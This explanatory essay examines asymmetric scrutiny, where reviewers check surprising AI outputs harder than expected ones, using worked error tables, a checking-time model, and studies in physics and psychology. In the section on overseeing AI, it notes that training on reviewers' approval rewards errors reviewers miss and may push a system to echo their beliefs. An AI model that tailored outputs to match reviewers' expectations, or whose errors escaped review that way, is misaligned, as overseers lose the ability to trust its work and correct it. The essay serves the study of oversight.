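# Asymmetric Scrutiny: When Reviewers Check Only the AI Outputs That Surprise Them

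## What it means to check only surprising outputs

Asymmetric scrutiny means checking results more carefully when they conflict with one's expectations than when they fit them. Anyone who reviews more work than they can fully verify is prone to it, and people who review AI output are usually in that position. The pattern is much older than AI. Its best-known example, about the charge of the electron, comes from Richard Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science*, a 1974 address to Caltech's graduating class.

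In work published in 1913, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged drops of oil as they rose and fell between two metal plates. His value was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Richard Feynman, later measurements were each a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. Physicists who got a value far above Millikan's assumed something was wrong and searched until they found a reason to discard it. When their value was close to his, they "didn't look so hard". Nobody in this account cheats, and each search may well have found a real fault, but faults also remained in the measurements close to Millikan's.

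Feynman's story is safer as a description of a mechanism than as a record of two decades of physics. He gave no source, and the table of published values in *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise. Millikan's figure was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and reports stayed near it until 1928. Then a different method, based on X-rays, gave 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, and most later values were close to the modern 1.602. DavePhD, a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's version outright, quoting a 1935 survey that already described the conflict between the two methods. One episode does fit the story. When Raymond Birge reviewed the physical constants in 1929, he set aside the new, higher X-ray value, arguing that such pioneering work probably contained unsuspected errors. He then averaged Millikan's result with a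 less accurate X-ray value that agreed with it.

Better data exist for other constants. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, note that four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s differ from the later value by about 17 km/s. They quote one possible cause from a post-mortem: the investigator looks for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and "Then he stops!" Klein and Roodman also took four quantities from particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each new measurement with the average accepted at the time and with the modern average. The measurements were closer to the old averages (a chi-square misfit of 131, against 250 for the modern values, on about 83 degrees of freedom). They do not call this proof. Laboratories that share a technique also share its undiscovered faults, and that alone could produce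 the clustering.

### A batch of 1,000 outputs

A reviewer's *expectation*, or prior, is what the reviewer believed about the right answer before seeing the AI's output. A *surprising output* conflicts with that expectation, and an *expected output* fits it. Whether an output is surprising therefore depends on the reviewer. The same change to a program may surprise a newcomer but look ordinary to the engineer who maintains it. *Checking effort* is the work a reviewer puts into verification, measured in minutes, sources opened, tests run or, when the reviewer is an AI system, tool calls. A review can fail because the reviewer accepts a wrong output (an *escaped error*) or because the reviewer refuses or changes a correct one (a *wrongful rejection*).

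Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewer finds 150 of the outputs surprising, of which 60 are wrong and 90 are correct. The reviewer checks all 150 without making a mistake and accepts the other 850 with little or no reading.

| | Surprising: reviewer checks | Expected: reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 caught | 40 escape | 100 |
| Right | 90 cleared | 810 accepted | 900 |
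| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The reviewer logged 60 errors in 1,000 outputs, a rate of 6%, but the true rate is 10%. The reviewer missed 40 errors, which is 4.7% of the 850 outputs accepted without a check.

Surprise is a reasonable guide here. Of the surprising outputs, 40% are wrong, which makes them more than eight times as likely to be wrong as expected ones. A reviewer who checked 150 outputs at random would have caught only 15 errors on average. Whether the other 850 are also worth some checking depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error does. The habit appears to work very well, because every check ends in a verdict the reviewer can defend and many uncover a mistake. But the log would look the same if the 850 contained no errors. The reviewer could correct the 6% error estimate only by checking some of the accepted outputs.

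The example simplifies real reviewing in two ways. First, its checks are perfect, so no correct output is rejected. In practice, a reviewer who distrusts a surprising output may reject it even when it is correct, which puts the 90 correct but surprising outputs at risk. Second, real reviewers rarely follow the rule so strictly. They glance at some expected outputs and skip some surprising ones, which reduces the difference between the columns but doesn't eliminate it.

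The 40 escaped errors are the ones that agree with what the reviewer already believed, so they are not a random sample of the 100. Many of them will be *shared errors*, mistakes that the AI makes and the reviewer would also make or believe. Ferman and Finamor (2025) explain in *There must be an error here!* why this matters for research that relies on code. If the chance of catching a coding error doesn't depend on the result it produces, the remaining errors add scatter to the published findings, but if people catch errors mainly when the result looks odd, the remaining errors push the findings toward what people expected. For example, if the AI errs upward as often as downward in a batch of estimates and the reviewer expects high numbers, the reviewer corrects the low errors and leaves the high ones. The average of the reviewed batch is then too high, although the raw batch had no such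 bias.

A case from political science shows how easily an error can go unnoticed when the results look plausible. In *Fooling Ourselves*, Nuzzo (2015) describes how the statistician Andrew Gelman learned that one variable had the wrong sign in a paper he had published five years earlier on how Democratic candidates could win more votes. An undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, had found the mistake while trying to replicate the work. Gelman explained that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which prompt the analyst to look for a mistake, but these results had "seemed perfectly reasonable". According to the correction, readers should treat everything in the paper's crucial section as wrong until proved otherwise. Nuzzo calls this pattern asymmetric attention, and some psychologists call it disconfirmation bias. The LessWrong post *Error detection bias in research* describes the same pattern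 in a researcher who runs an analysis, dislikes the result, rechecks the code carefully, and sometimes finds a mistake.

### Confirmation bias, automation bias and high stakes

Asymmetric scrutiny is easy to confuse with the wider category of confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a standard review of the psychology, uses that term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what a person already believes. Asymmetric scrutiny concerns only how much checking an output receives. A reviewer can spend the same effort on every output and still interpret the evidence in favor of their existing beliefs.

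In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants stated how confident they were, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They spent roughly equal time on every answer, so there was little room for asymmetric effort. Participants still finished the research more confident in the AI's answer than when they started, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did carry some information. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. That inference is reasonable when the search would probably have exposed an error, but these participants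 were not specialists in the subjects they were researching, so finding nothing was weak evidence. Requiring reviewers to spend equal time on every output would remove the asymmetry in effort but leave this problem in place.

Automation bias depends on where an answer comes from. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. It can work in the opposite direction from asymmetric scrutiny, because a biased reviewer accepts the machine's answer even when other evidence conflicts with it. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A reviewer who treated the 1,000 outputs this way would accept all of them, log no errors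 and miss all 100. The remedies may also differ. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in novices and experts alike, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Telling reviewers to trust their surprise more would be reasonable advice against automation bias if they could follow it, but it would not help them catch the 40 errors that didn't surprise them.

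The same reviewer can also show both biases in one afternoon. They may overrule the AI on a familiar subject whenever its output differs from what they know, and defer to it on everything else. Someone reading a log of accepted and rejected outputs could not tell which habit had let a given error through.

Some uneven checking is a response to stakes rather than a bias. An engineer may test a change to a payment system harder than a change to the colour of a button because a mistake there would do more harm, and that reason holds even when the payment code looks as expected. The two motives overlap, since people often look hardest at work that is both important and odd. To separate them, an observer has to hold the stakes fixed and vary only whether the result is expected. Ferman and Finamor did this with applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. Every applicant faced the same trap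 in a data task, but they were randomly assigned to versions in which falling into it initially gave either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice the trap when the result was unexpected, though more than nine in ten missed it in either case.

### Reviewers who have no expectation

A reviewer who doesn't know what a right answer should look like cannot be surprised by a wrong one. This is common when the AI works in a field that the reviewer does not know. Recchia and colleagues suggest that it also explains part of an influential 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that on factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model fewer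 messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one), and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. They infer that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise took the model's. The evidence is indirect, since people might also talk longer about harder questions. But this strategy would produce the gain without anyone evaluating an argument, and it would stop helping once the model could correctly answer every question that the person could.

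The less a reviewer knows, the better the AI looks in the reviewer's records. Suppose the reviewer in the running example has expectations about only half of the outputs, and errors are equally common in both halves. Half as many outputs are now surprising: 30 wrong ones and 45 correct ones. The logged error rate is 3%, but the true rate is still 10%, and 70 errors go undetected.

A reviewer who has no view of the answer beforehand may still have a view of how reliable the AI is. The participants in the freelancer experiment knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Someone in that position can adopt the output as their own belief on first reading, and then be surprised by anything that contradicts it. If asked afterwards, they may sincerely say that they expected the answer. Expectation therefore refers to what the reviewer believed just before seeing the output.

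### Why this matters for overseeing AI

People now approve more AI-written code, AI-suggested data labels and AI answers than they can fully check. When nobody has chosen a rule for which outputs to check, reviewers check the ones that surprise them. Organisations also give part of the work to an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or reviews the output of an AI system. An AI judge can have expectations in the sense used here, such as the answer it would have given, and the same table applies to it.

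Reviewers' verdicts are also used as training feedback. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system, usually with the aim of improving the system by training it on the judge's evaluations. In the running example, that feedback would mark 940 outputs as good, including 40 that are wrong. Training would discourage the mistakes that surprise this reviewer and reward the rest. Suppose a round of training halves the surprising errors, from 60 to 30, and leaves the other 40 unchanged. The logged error rate would halve, from 6% to 3%, but the true rate would fall only from 10% to 7%. The share of errors that the reviewer misses would rise from 40% to 57%.

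## How much checking a surprising output deserves

A reviewer who looks harder at surprising outputs is treating surprise as evidence of an error. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the strength of that evidence. In the batch of 1,000 outputs, surprise occurs in 60% of the 100 wrong outputs and 10% of the 900 correct ones:

P(wrong | surprising) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

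P(wrong | expected) = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.85 = 4.7%

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the reviewer reads an output, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9, or 10%. Surprise is six times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, so a surprising output has odds of 6 to 9, or 40%, which is four times the original risk. A lack of surprise multiplies the original odds by four ninths, to 4 to 81, or about 5%, so it only about halves the risk.

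Checking surprising outputs more closely makes sense only if surprise is more common among wrong outputs than among correct ones. For a yes-or-no question, that holds if the reviewer's own guesses are better than chance and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%. Over 1,000 questions they disagree on 340, and the AI is wrong on 70 of those, or 21%. Where they agree, it is wrong 4.5% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for this reviewer to check the output, but the AI is still right in about four out of five disagreements, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule it.

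Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose the reviewer is still right on 700 of the 1,000 questions but makes the same mistake as the AI on 80 of the AI's 100 errors. The reviewer and the AI disagree on 240 questions, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them (8.3%). They agree on the other 760, and the AI is wrong on 80 of those (10.5%). Even though the reviewer is well above chance, they would find slightly more errors per output checked by checking the outputs that don't surprise them.

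### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Scientists make a similar inference when they judge a study's quality by its result. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes two experiments that Jonathan Koehler published in 1993. In the first, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies of low or high quality. They rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially when those beliefs were strong.

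The second experiment tested experts on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each judged a made-up report of a telepathy experiment, with good or bad methods and, in most versions, a positive or negative result. Both groups preferred reports that agreed with their views. The preference was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant and was based on about 40 sceptics.

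Some of this preference could be rational. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that telepathy does not exist and thinks that half of all studies are good. Suppose also that good studies reach the right answer 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. After a positive result, the sceptic should lower the estimated chance that the study is good from 50% to 30%. After a negative result, the sceptic should raise it from 50% to 59%. A believer who is equally sure of the opposite should make the same adjustments in reverse, so the two will disagree about the study's quality even though neither has miscalculated. Stronger beliefs should also produce larger adjustments, as they did in Koehler's first experiment. The direction of his results is therefore not enough to distinguish bias from sound inference.

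The defence is strongest when reviewers cannot see the quality of the work directly. Koehler's experts could read how the experimenters had randomised the trials, separated sender from receiver and used judges who did not know the right answers, so they had less left to learn about the method from the result. Similarly, surprise is a good reason to test a piece of code, but a much weaker reason to mark it down after it has passed the tests.

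Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modeled the news market using the same inference in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers in the model can't directly observe a newspaper's accuracy, so they rate it higher when its reports match what they already believed. This is sound reasoning for each reader, but it lets a newspaper improve its reputation by slanting its reports towards its readers' beliefs, which leaves them less well informed. The slant shrinks when readers can later find out what happened. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval could create similar pressure to match what reviewers already believe.

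### Whether extra scrutiny is reasonable

Philosophers have debated the same habit in work on belief polarization, in which people who disagree read the same mixed evidence and move further apart. In the best-known experiment, by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Thomas Kelly asks whether this is unreasonable and distinguishes two ways of resisting unwelcome evidence.

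A dogmatist reasons that because a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and can safely be ignored. Kelly takes the idea from a paradox by the philosopher Saul Kripke and accepts the usual answer, that new evidence may remove the dogmatist's justification for the belief, and with it the grounds for dismissing the evidence. A doubter can instead examine the evidence, as Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, does in Kelly's example. Cebes doubts that the soul is immortal, so when Socrates argues that it is, he goes through the argument unusually carefully and finds a real equivocation. He rejects the argument because of that flaw, which would count just as much if a believer had found it. A reviewer who rejects a program because "that can't be right" is reasoning like the dogmatist, while one who can point to the faulty line is in Cebes's position.

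Kelly treats how much to scrutinize an argument as a practical question. Whether to spend another ten minutes on it can depend on having a plane to catch, even though that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Kelly also does not think scientists are unreasonable to put far more effort into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for results that current theory already covers. He is more cautious about individuals, whose opinions may not deserve as much confidence as a mature scientific theory.

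Unequal scrutiny still skews what a person knows. Someone who looks for other explanations only when a result is unwelcome will know many alternatives to unwelcome conclusions but few to welcome ones. Kelly argues that a person unaware of this skew can reasonably believe what their evidence supports, but that anyone who knows about it should become less confident in the beliefs it favored. The reviewer in the running example is aware of the skew because they know that all 60 logged errors came from the 150 outputs that were checked.

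Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it reasonable to give more credence to studies that agree with a well-supported belief, but they criticised their subjects for then using those studies to strengthen the same belief. Kelly objects that discounting contrary evidence makes the conclusion depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If two equally reliable experts disagree, a person who discounts in this way will side with whichever expert spoke first. A full Bayesian calculation avoids this problem because the second expert's testimony also lowers trust in the first. A surprising output should therefore count slightly against the reviewer's expectation, and against earlier outputs accepted because they matched that expectation.

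One reply to Kelly is that people can scrutinize evidence without being open to changing their minds. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) calls scrutiny virtuous only if the contrary evidence has a real chance of lowering the person's confidence. If the person's mind was closed from the start, the scrutiny is vicious and has the same faults as dogmatism, because the person never uses all the available evidence and anyone who knows what a piece of evidence concludes could predict whether they will dismiss it. That seems right, and it suggests judging a review partly by how many surprising outputs the reviewer clears. In the running example, the reviewer clears 90 of the 150 surprising outputs. A reviewer of the same batch who cleared only ten would be rejecting correct work, however long each check took.

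The Bayesian defence also covers only half of the asymmetry. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) grants that contrary information can deserve a harder look, but doesn't accept this as a general excuse for motivated reasoning. Four studies in the dissertation found that people also treat weak information, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it supports a conclusion they prefer. A strong prior belief may explain why someone distrusts a good study that contradicts it, but it doesn't make an anecdote good evidence. These studies concern what people want to be true, which is not always what they expect. Still, a reviewer could make the same mistake by demanding a test run of a surprising program but accepting a tidy explanation of an expected one.

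Unequal costs provide a less controversial reason for unequal standards. MacCoun gives a threshold from decision theory: accept a claim only if the probability that it is true exceeds

p* = u(FP) / [u(FP) + u(FN)]

where u(FP) is the harm of accepting a false claim and u(FN) the harm of rejecting a true one. In a review, these are the costs of an escaped error and a wrongful rejection. If an escaped error is 60 times as costly, p* is 60/61, or 98.4%. An expected output in the running example has a 95.3% chance of being right, so the reviewer should not accept even that one unread. MacCoun adds that the threshold can justify different verdicts but not different readings of how strong the same evidence is.

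### A model of checking time

The threshold p* applies to a reviewer who must accept or reject an output as it stands. Most reviewers can also keep looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long they should look, using mathematics that Bernard Koopman developed in the 1940s for naval searches. The model measures everything in minutes and has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
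|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that the output contains an error | 40% if surprising, 4.7% if expected |
| V | Minutes the reviewer spends checking | To be chosen |
| κ (kappa) | Average time to find an error that is there | 5 minutes |
| R | Time to repair an error once found | 10 minutes |
| c | Cost of an escaped error to whoever deals with it later | 600 minutes |

If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

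s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

With κ at 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. Each further minute finds a fixed share of the errors that remain, so returns fall as the check goes on. The expected cost of an output is the time spent checking, plus the repair if the reviewer finds an error, plus the later damage if the reviewer misses one:

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

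Catching an error saves c − R minutes, here 590. After V minutes, one more minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about (q/κ) × exp(−V/κ). The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute:

(q/κ) × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The *checking threshold*, q†, is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If q is below q†, V* is zero. In the example, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A surprising output deserves about 19 minutes of checking (5 × ln(40/0.85)), and an expected one about 9 minutes (5 × ln(4.7/0.85)).

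A surprising output is more than eight times as likely to be wrong as an expected one, but it deserves only about twice as much checking time. Most of its errors will turn up early in the check, and after that the reviewer is probably checking a correct output. Expected outputs take less time each, but there are so many that they account for 72% of all checking time, about 121 hours out of 170.

Under this policy, about 8.5 of the 100 errors escape, about seven of them in expected outputs. If the reviewer spread the same 170 hours evenly, at about ten minutes per output, 13 would escape. In the model, using surprise to allocate checking time therefore catches four or five more errors in the same number of hours. If the reviewer checked the surprising outputs for 19 minutes each and accepted the rest unread, 41 errors would escape. This would save the 121 hours of checking, but repairs and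 later damage would bring the total to about 200 hours more than under the best policy.

After the best amount of checking, 0.85% of outputs are still wrong in both the surprising and the expected group. Lijo concludes that as long as an AI system's error rate stays above q†, a better system makes a well-informed reviewer faster but does not reduce the number of errors that escape. If the error rate halves, the reviewer spends about 3.5 fewer minutes checking each output, and the same 0.85% gets through. Better tools would reduce escapes by making checking easier. If they halved κ, both q† and the number of errors that get past the reviewer would fall by half.

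### When the reviewer can skip expected outputs

The two-to-one ratio depends on the numbers in the example, especially the harm from a missed error. The times below keep κ at 5 and R at 10.

| Cost of an escaped error | Checking threshold | Surprising output | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 7 minutes | none |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |

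When an escaped error wastes between about 23 minutes and just under two hours, the best policy is strict asymmetric scrutiny, which means checking every surprising output and no expected ones. Above that range, a surprising output always deserves 10.7 minutes more checking than an expected one. Both checking times grow with the stakes, so the ratio between them shrinks, and it is about three to two when an error wastes 100 hours. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to check both kinds of output for longer and to make the two checking times proportionally closer.

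This also means that a reviewer can neglect expected outputs without misjudging the AI. Lijo notes that someone else often bears the consequences of an error the reviewer misses. If a mistake wastes ten hours of the organisation's time but causes the reviewer only one hour of embarrassment and rework, the reviewer's private threshold is 10%, and accepting expected outputs unread is sensible for the reviewer. Better information about error rates would not change that reviewer's behaviour.

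### Believing that expected outputs are safe

Suppose the reviewer does lose the full ten hours when an error escapes, but believes that expected outputs fail only 0.5% of the time, when the true rate is 4.7%. The believed rate is below the threshold of 0.85%, so a reviewer who applies the model correctly will cut checking time from nine minutes to zero, and all 40 errors will escape. The mistaken belief can also persist, because someone who doesn't check expected outputs will find no errors in them and may take that as support.

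Lijo derives the cost of such a belief in general. Let the reviewer think the error rate is m times lower than it is, so that they act on q/m instead of q. If they still check at all, they spend κ ln(m) fewer minutes, and the share of outputs that escape with an error rises from q† to m × q†. Each extra escaped error costs c − R minutes more than catching it would have. Because q† is κ/(c − R), the extra damage comes to exactly κ(m − 1) minutes per output. Subtracting the checking time saved leaves

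loss = κ(m − 1 − ln m)

For m = 10 and κ = 5, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes of checking per output but causes 45 minutes of extra damage. Measuring only the time spent checking would show a saving, even though the net loss is 33.5 minutes per output.

The formula also covers under-trust, where m is less than one. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is (m = 0.1) spends 11.5 minutes too long on each output but gets 4.5 minutes back because fewer errors escape. The net loss is 7 minutes, about a fifth of the loss from over-trust, because checking time depends on the logarithm of the believed error rate, while escaped errors are proportional to m. A tenfold misjudgement changes checking time by 11.5 minutes in either direction, but over-trust lets through ten times as many errors, while under-trust can at most reduce the errors to none. Lijo advises people who can't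 avoid misjudging an AI to "be wrong in the paranoid direction". The direction hardly matters for small misjudgements. Getting the rate wrong by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes with over-trust and 1 minute with under-trust.

The loss from over-trust stops growing once the reviewer stops checking. In the example, the belief is too optimistic by a factor of 9.4, but checking already reaches zero when m is 5.6. The actual loss is therefore 14.2 minutes for each expected output, rather than the 31 minutes or so that the formula would give. Over 850 outputs, this comes to the 200 hours calculated above. Under-trust by the same factor would lead to a loss of 6.7 minutes per output.

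### Where the model breaks

Lijo assumes that an output contains at most one error that matters and that every repair is sound. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer sets a checking time in advance and reads the whole output instead of stopping at the first error. The results change only a little if the reviewer does stop at the first error. Escapes are then 0.84% when 2% of outputs are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are, so slightly more errors escape when the AI system is better.

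The exponential formula for finding errors matters more. It assumes that an error the reviewer hasn't found yet is equally likely to turn up in any minute of the check. When Lijo tried search curves in which that chance rises or falls over time, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, so the figures of 19 and 9 minutes would change. Over-trust still never made the review slower or let fewer errors through in 12 comparisons, and Lijo proves that this holds for any search curve. In 11 of the 12, over-trust made the review faster and let more errors through. No one has yet tested the model on people, although an AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment did check more when told of a higher error rate.

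The model also assumes that reviewers never find fault with a correct output, so a suspicious reviewer loses only time. This makes under-trust look less harmful than it is. In practice, a reviewer who expects to find a fault may "repair" a correct output and possibly introduce an error, so distrust is the less harmful mistake only while the reviewer can still recognise a correct output. Koehler's experts show how readily a critical reader finds something to object to. Most of their written comments were negative, and the well-designed studies did not draw significantly fewer negative comments than the poor ones.

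The reviewer must also know q for each kind of output, and the log of a surprise-driven review doesn't contain it for expected ones.

The most doubtful step for asymmetric scrutiny is using the same κ for surprising and expected outputs. Errors that match the reviewer's beliefs are harder to see than errors that surprise the reviewer. If they took 20 minutes to find on average instead of 5, the best checking time for an expected output would be under 7 minutes, and 29 of the 40 errors would still escape. If the average were above about 28 minutes, reading expected outputs would not be worth the time, even though each escaped error wastes ten hours. Some shared errors have no finite κ for a given reviewer, because the reviewer would never find them by rereading. Catching those takes a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's own judgement, such as running the code or opening the cited source.

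## Testing whether human reviewers check more when surprised

Lijo's model gives how long a reviewer should spend on a surprising output. Only experiments can show whether people spend more time on such outputs and whether the extra time helps them find errors. Psychologists have timed people's reactions to unwelcome evidence since at least the early 1990s, and several groups have recently run similar experiments with AI advice.

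### How the test works

The reviewer answers the question before seeing the AI's output, so the experimenter has a record of what they expected. The experimenter then randomly chooses whether to show an output that agrees or conflicts with that answer. If a real AI system answered every question instead, the conflicts would probably cluster on the hard ones, which people spend longer on anyway.

The experimenter records effort, verdict and accuracy separately, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a wrong output and still accept it, or reject a correct one after a glance. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. Suppose the reviewer gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right unaided, and the AI agrees with the reviewer on a random half of them:

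| | Output is right | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reviewer | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Conflicts with the reviewer | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The 15 wrong outputs that agree with the reviewer are shared errors. Asymmetric scrutiny predicts that reviewers will spend less effort checking outputs that agree with them and will miss most of these 15 errors. The 15 correct outputs that conflict with the reviewer show how often surprise leads reviewers to reject a correct output.

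A drawback of choosing at random is that the AI is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, however good the reviewer is. A reviewer who notices this will trust the AI less than a system that is right nine times in ten.

Even a large difference in effort would not prove that the reviewer missed errors by checking too little. The reviewer already believed the 15 shared errors and might have accepted them after any amount of rereading. To find out, the experimenter can require the same checks for every output on a random half of the trials. If reviewers catch more shared errors on those trials, too little checking was part of the problem. If they don't, more checking of that kind won't help. In their World Bank experiment, Ferman and Finamor dealt with part of this difficulty by giving every applicant the same trap.

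Asking for an answer in advance may also change the behaviour being studied, because people may defend a choice they have just made. Some experimenters instead record beliefs weeks earlier and accept the risk that people change their minds in between.

### What each measure of effort misses

No single measure captures how hard someone checked.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Time before the verdict | Whether the person was checking, hesitating or looking away from the screen |
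| Thoughts or objections listed | Whether they are distinct, and whether the person would have had them without being asked |
| Sources opened | Whether the person read them, and whether they could have exposed the error |
| Tests run | Whether the tests could have failed, and any checking done by reading alone |

Researchers often report reviewers' judgments of an output, such as confidence, acceptance or ratings of accuracy, instead of how much they checked it. A person can doubt a result without checking it, so more doubt after a surprise is not evidence of more checking.

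### Waiting for a test strip to change colour

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published one of the founding experiments in 1992. They told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people who hoped to see green waited much longer before accepting the result.

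Everyone saw the same unchanged strip, so its meaning must explain the difference in waiting time. But Ditto and Lopez varied whether the result was welcome without separately varying whether it was expected. Most participants presumably expected to be healthy, so the bad result was probably surprising as well as unwelcome, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also can't show whether waiting improves accuracy, because the strip contained no information.

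Ditto and Lopez found the same pattern when people judged a student's intelligence from a series of unflattering cards and could stop whenever they reached a conclusion. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, while people who disliked the student soon stopped. This study also varied which conclusion people preferred.

A later experiment by Ditto and colleagues, summarised by Renner in *Biased Reasoning*, tested whether people who receive bad news examine it or merely resist it. The researchers varied how reliable the enzyme test appeared to be. People who received good news accepted it whether or not the test seemed reliable. People who received bad news took the test's reliability into account. They accepted the result of a reliable test about as readily as others accepted good news, but were more doubtful when the test seemed unreliable.

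Renner's 2004 study separated what people expected from what they wanted. At a health screening in Berlin, 590 people stated the cholesterol level they expected and then learned their actual level. They did the same six months later. After the first test, people doubted bad news only when it was unexpected. After the second, people who got unexpected good news doubted it if it contradicted their first result. Those who had expected good news accepted it whether or not the two results matched.

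This suggests that surprise makes people more careful even when the news is welcome. However, only 45 people received unexpected good news at the second screening, and Renner measured how accurate they thought the test was, not what they did to check it. People whose cholesterol surprised them may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

In two later experiments, Gamp and Renner (2016), in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback*, assigned the news at random. They invented a fatigue syndrome and told some participants that their risk of developing it was 28%. In the first experiment, people who had expected a higher figure then rated their risk at 4.2 on a ten-point scale, against 2.6 for those who had expected a lower one. The second experiment, with 565 participants, gave a similar result. Expectations affected how people took good news, but this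 is weak evidence that surprise made them check it more, because someone who starts with a higher estimate can reasonably end with a higher one after reading the same report, without checking anything.

### Reading arguments on the other side

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith timed people as they read arguments that fitted or challenged their beliefs. They proposed that people deliberately search their memory for material to refute arguments that challenge their beliefs, but not arguments that fit them. If so, people should take longer to read the challenging arguments and produce more thoughts about them, mostly objections.

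In the first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues such as the death penalty and hitting children. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion. The students had stated their beliefs four to six weeks earlier. They were asked to judge how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it. A computer recorded how long each argument stayed on the screen, about 12 seconds on average.

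The main comparison used only students with strong views on an issue. They spent longer reading arguments incompatible with their views on all seven issues, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the same five issues, they rated incompatible arguments about half as strong as compatible ones. The students then had three minutes per issue to list their thoughts about one of the conclusions. Students who disagreed with the conclusion listed significantly more thoughts than those who agreed on three issues. On the five issues with a significant difference in reading time, most of the thoughts from students who disagreed were objections.

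The two exceptions were the death sentence for minors and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues, but their figures only weakly support this. Students rated their knowledge of both issues at 2.48 on a four-point scale and their knowledge of gay and lesbian adoption at 2.50, yet adoption showed a strong effect. The death penalty also showed the effect, though students felt no more strongly about it than about blood alcohol checks.

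The second experiment tested 85 students at Brown University who knew similar amounts about the death penalty. All read the same argument for abolishing it. Those who disagreed listed 5.21 thoughts on average, about four of them objections, while those who agreed listed 3.45. The students worked on paper, so the experiment did not record reading times.

The longer lists contain fewer distinct objections than their length suggests. In both experiments, students sometimes wrote the same objection twice in different words, although the instructions asked for distinct thoughts. In the second experiment, students who disagreed with the argument and felt strongly about the subject did this most. Edwards and Smith suggest that such students may still want to object after they have run out of new objections, or may be too agitated to notice that they are repeating themselves. Similarly, a reviewer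 who writes six comments on a surprising output may have found only two problems.

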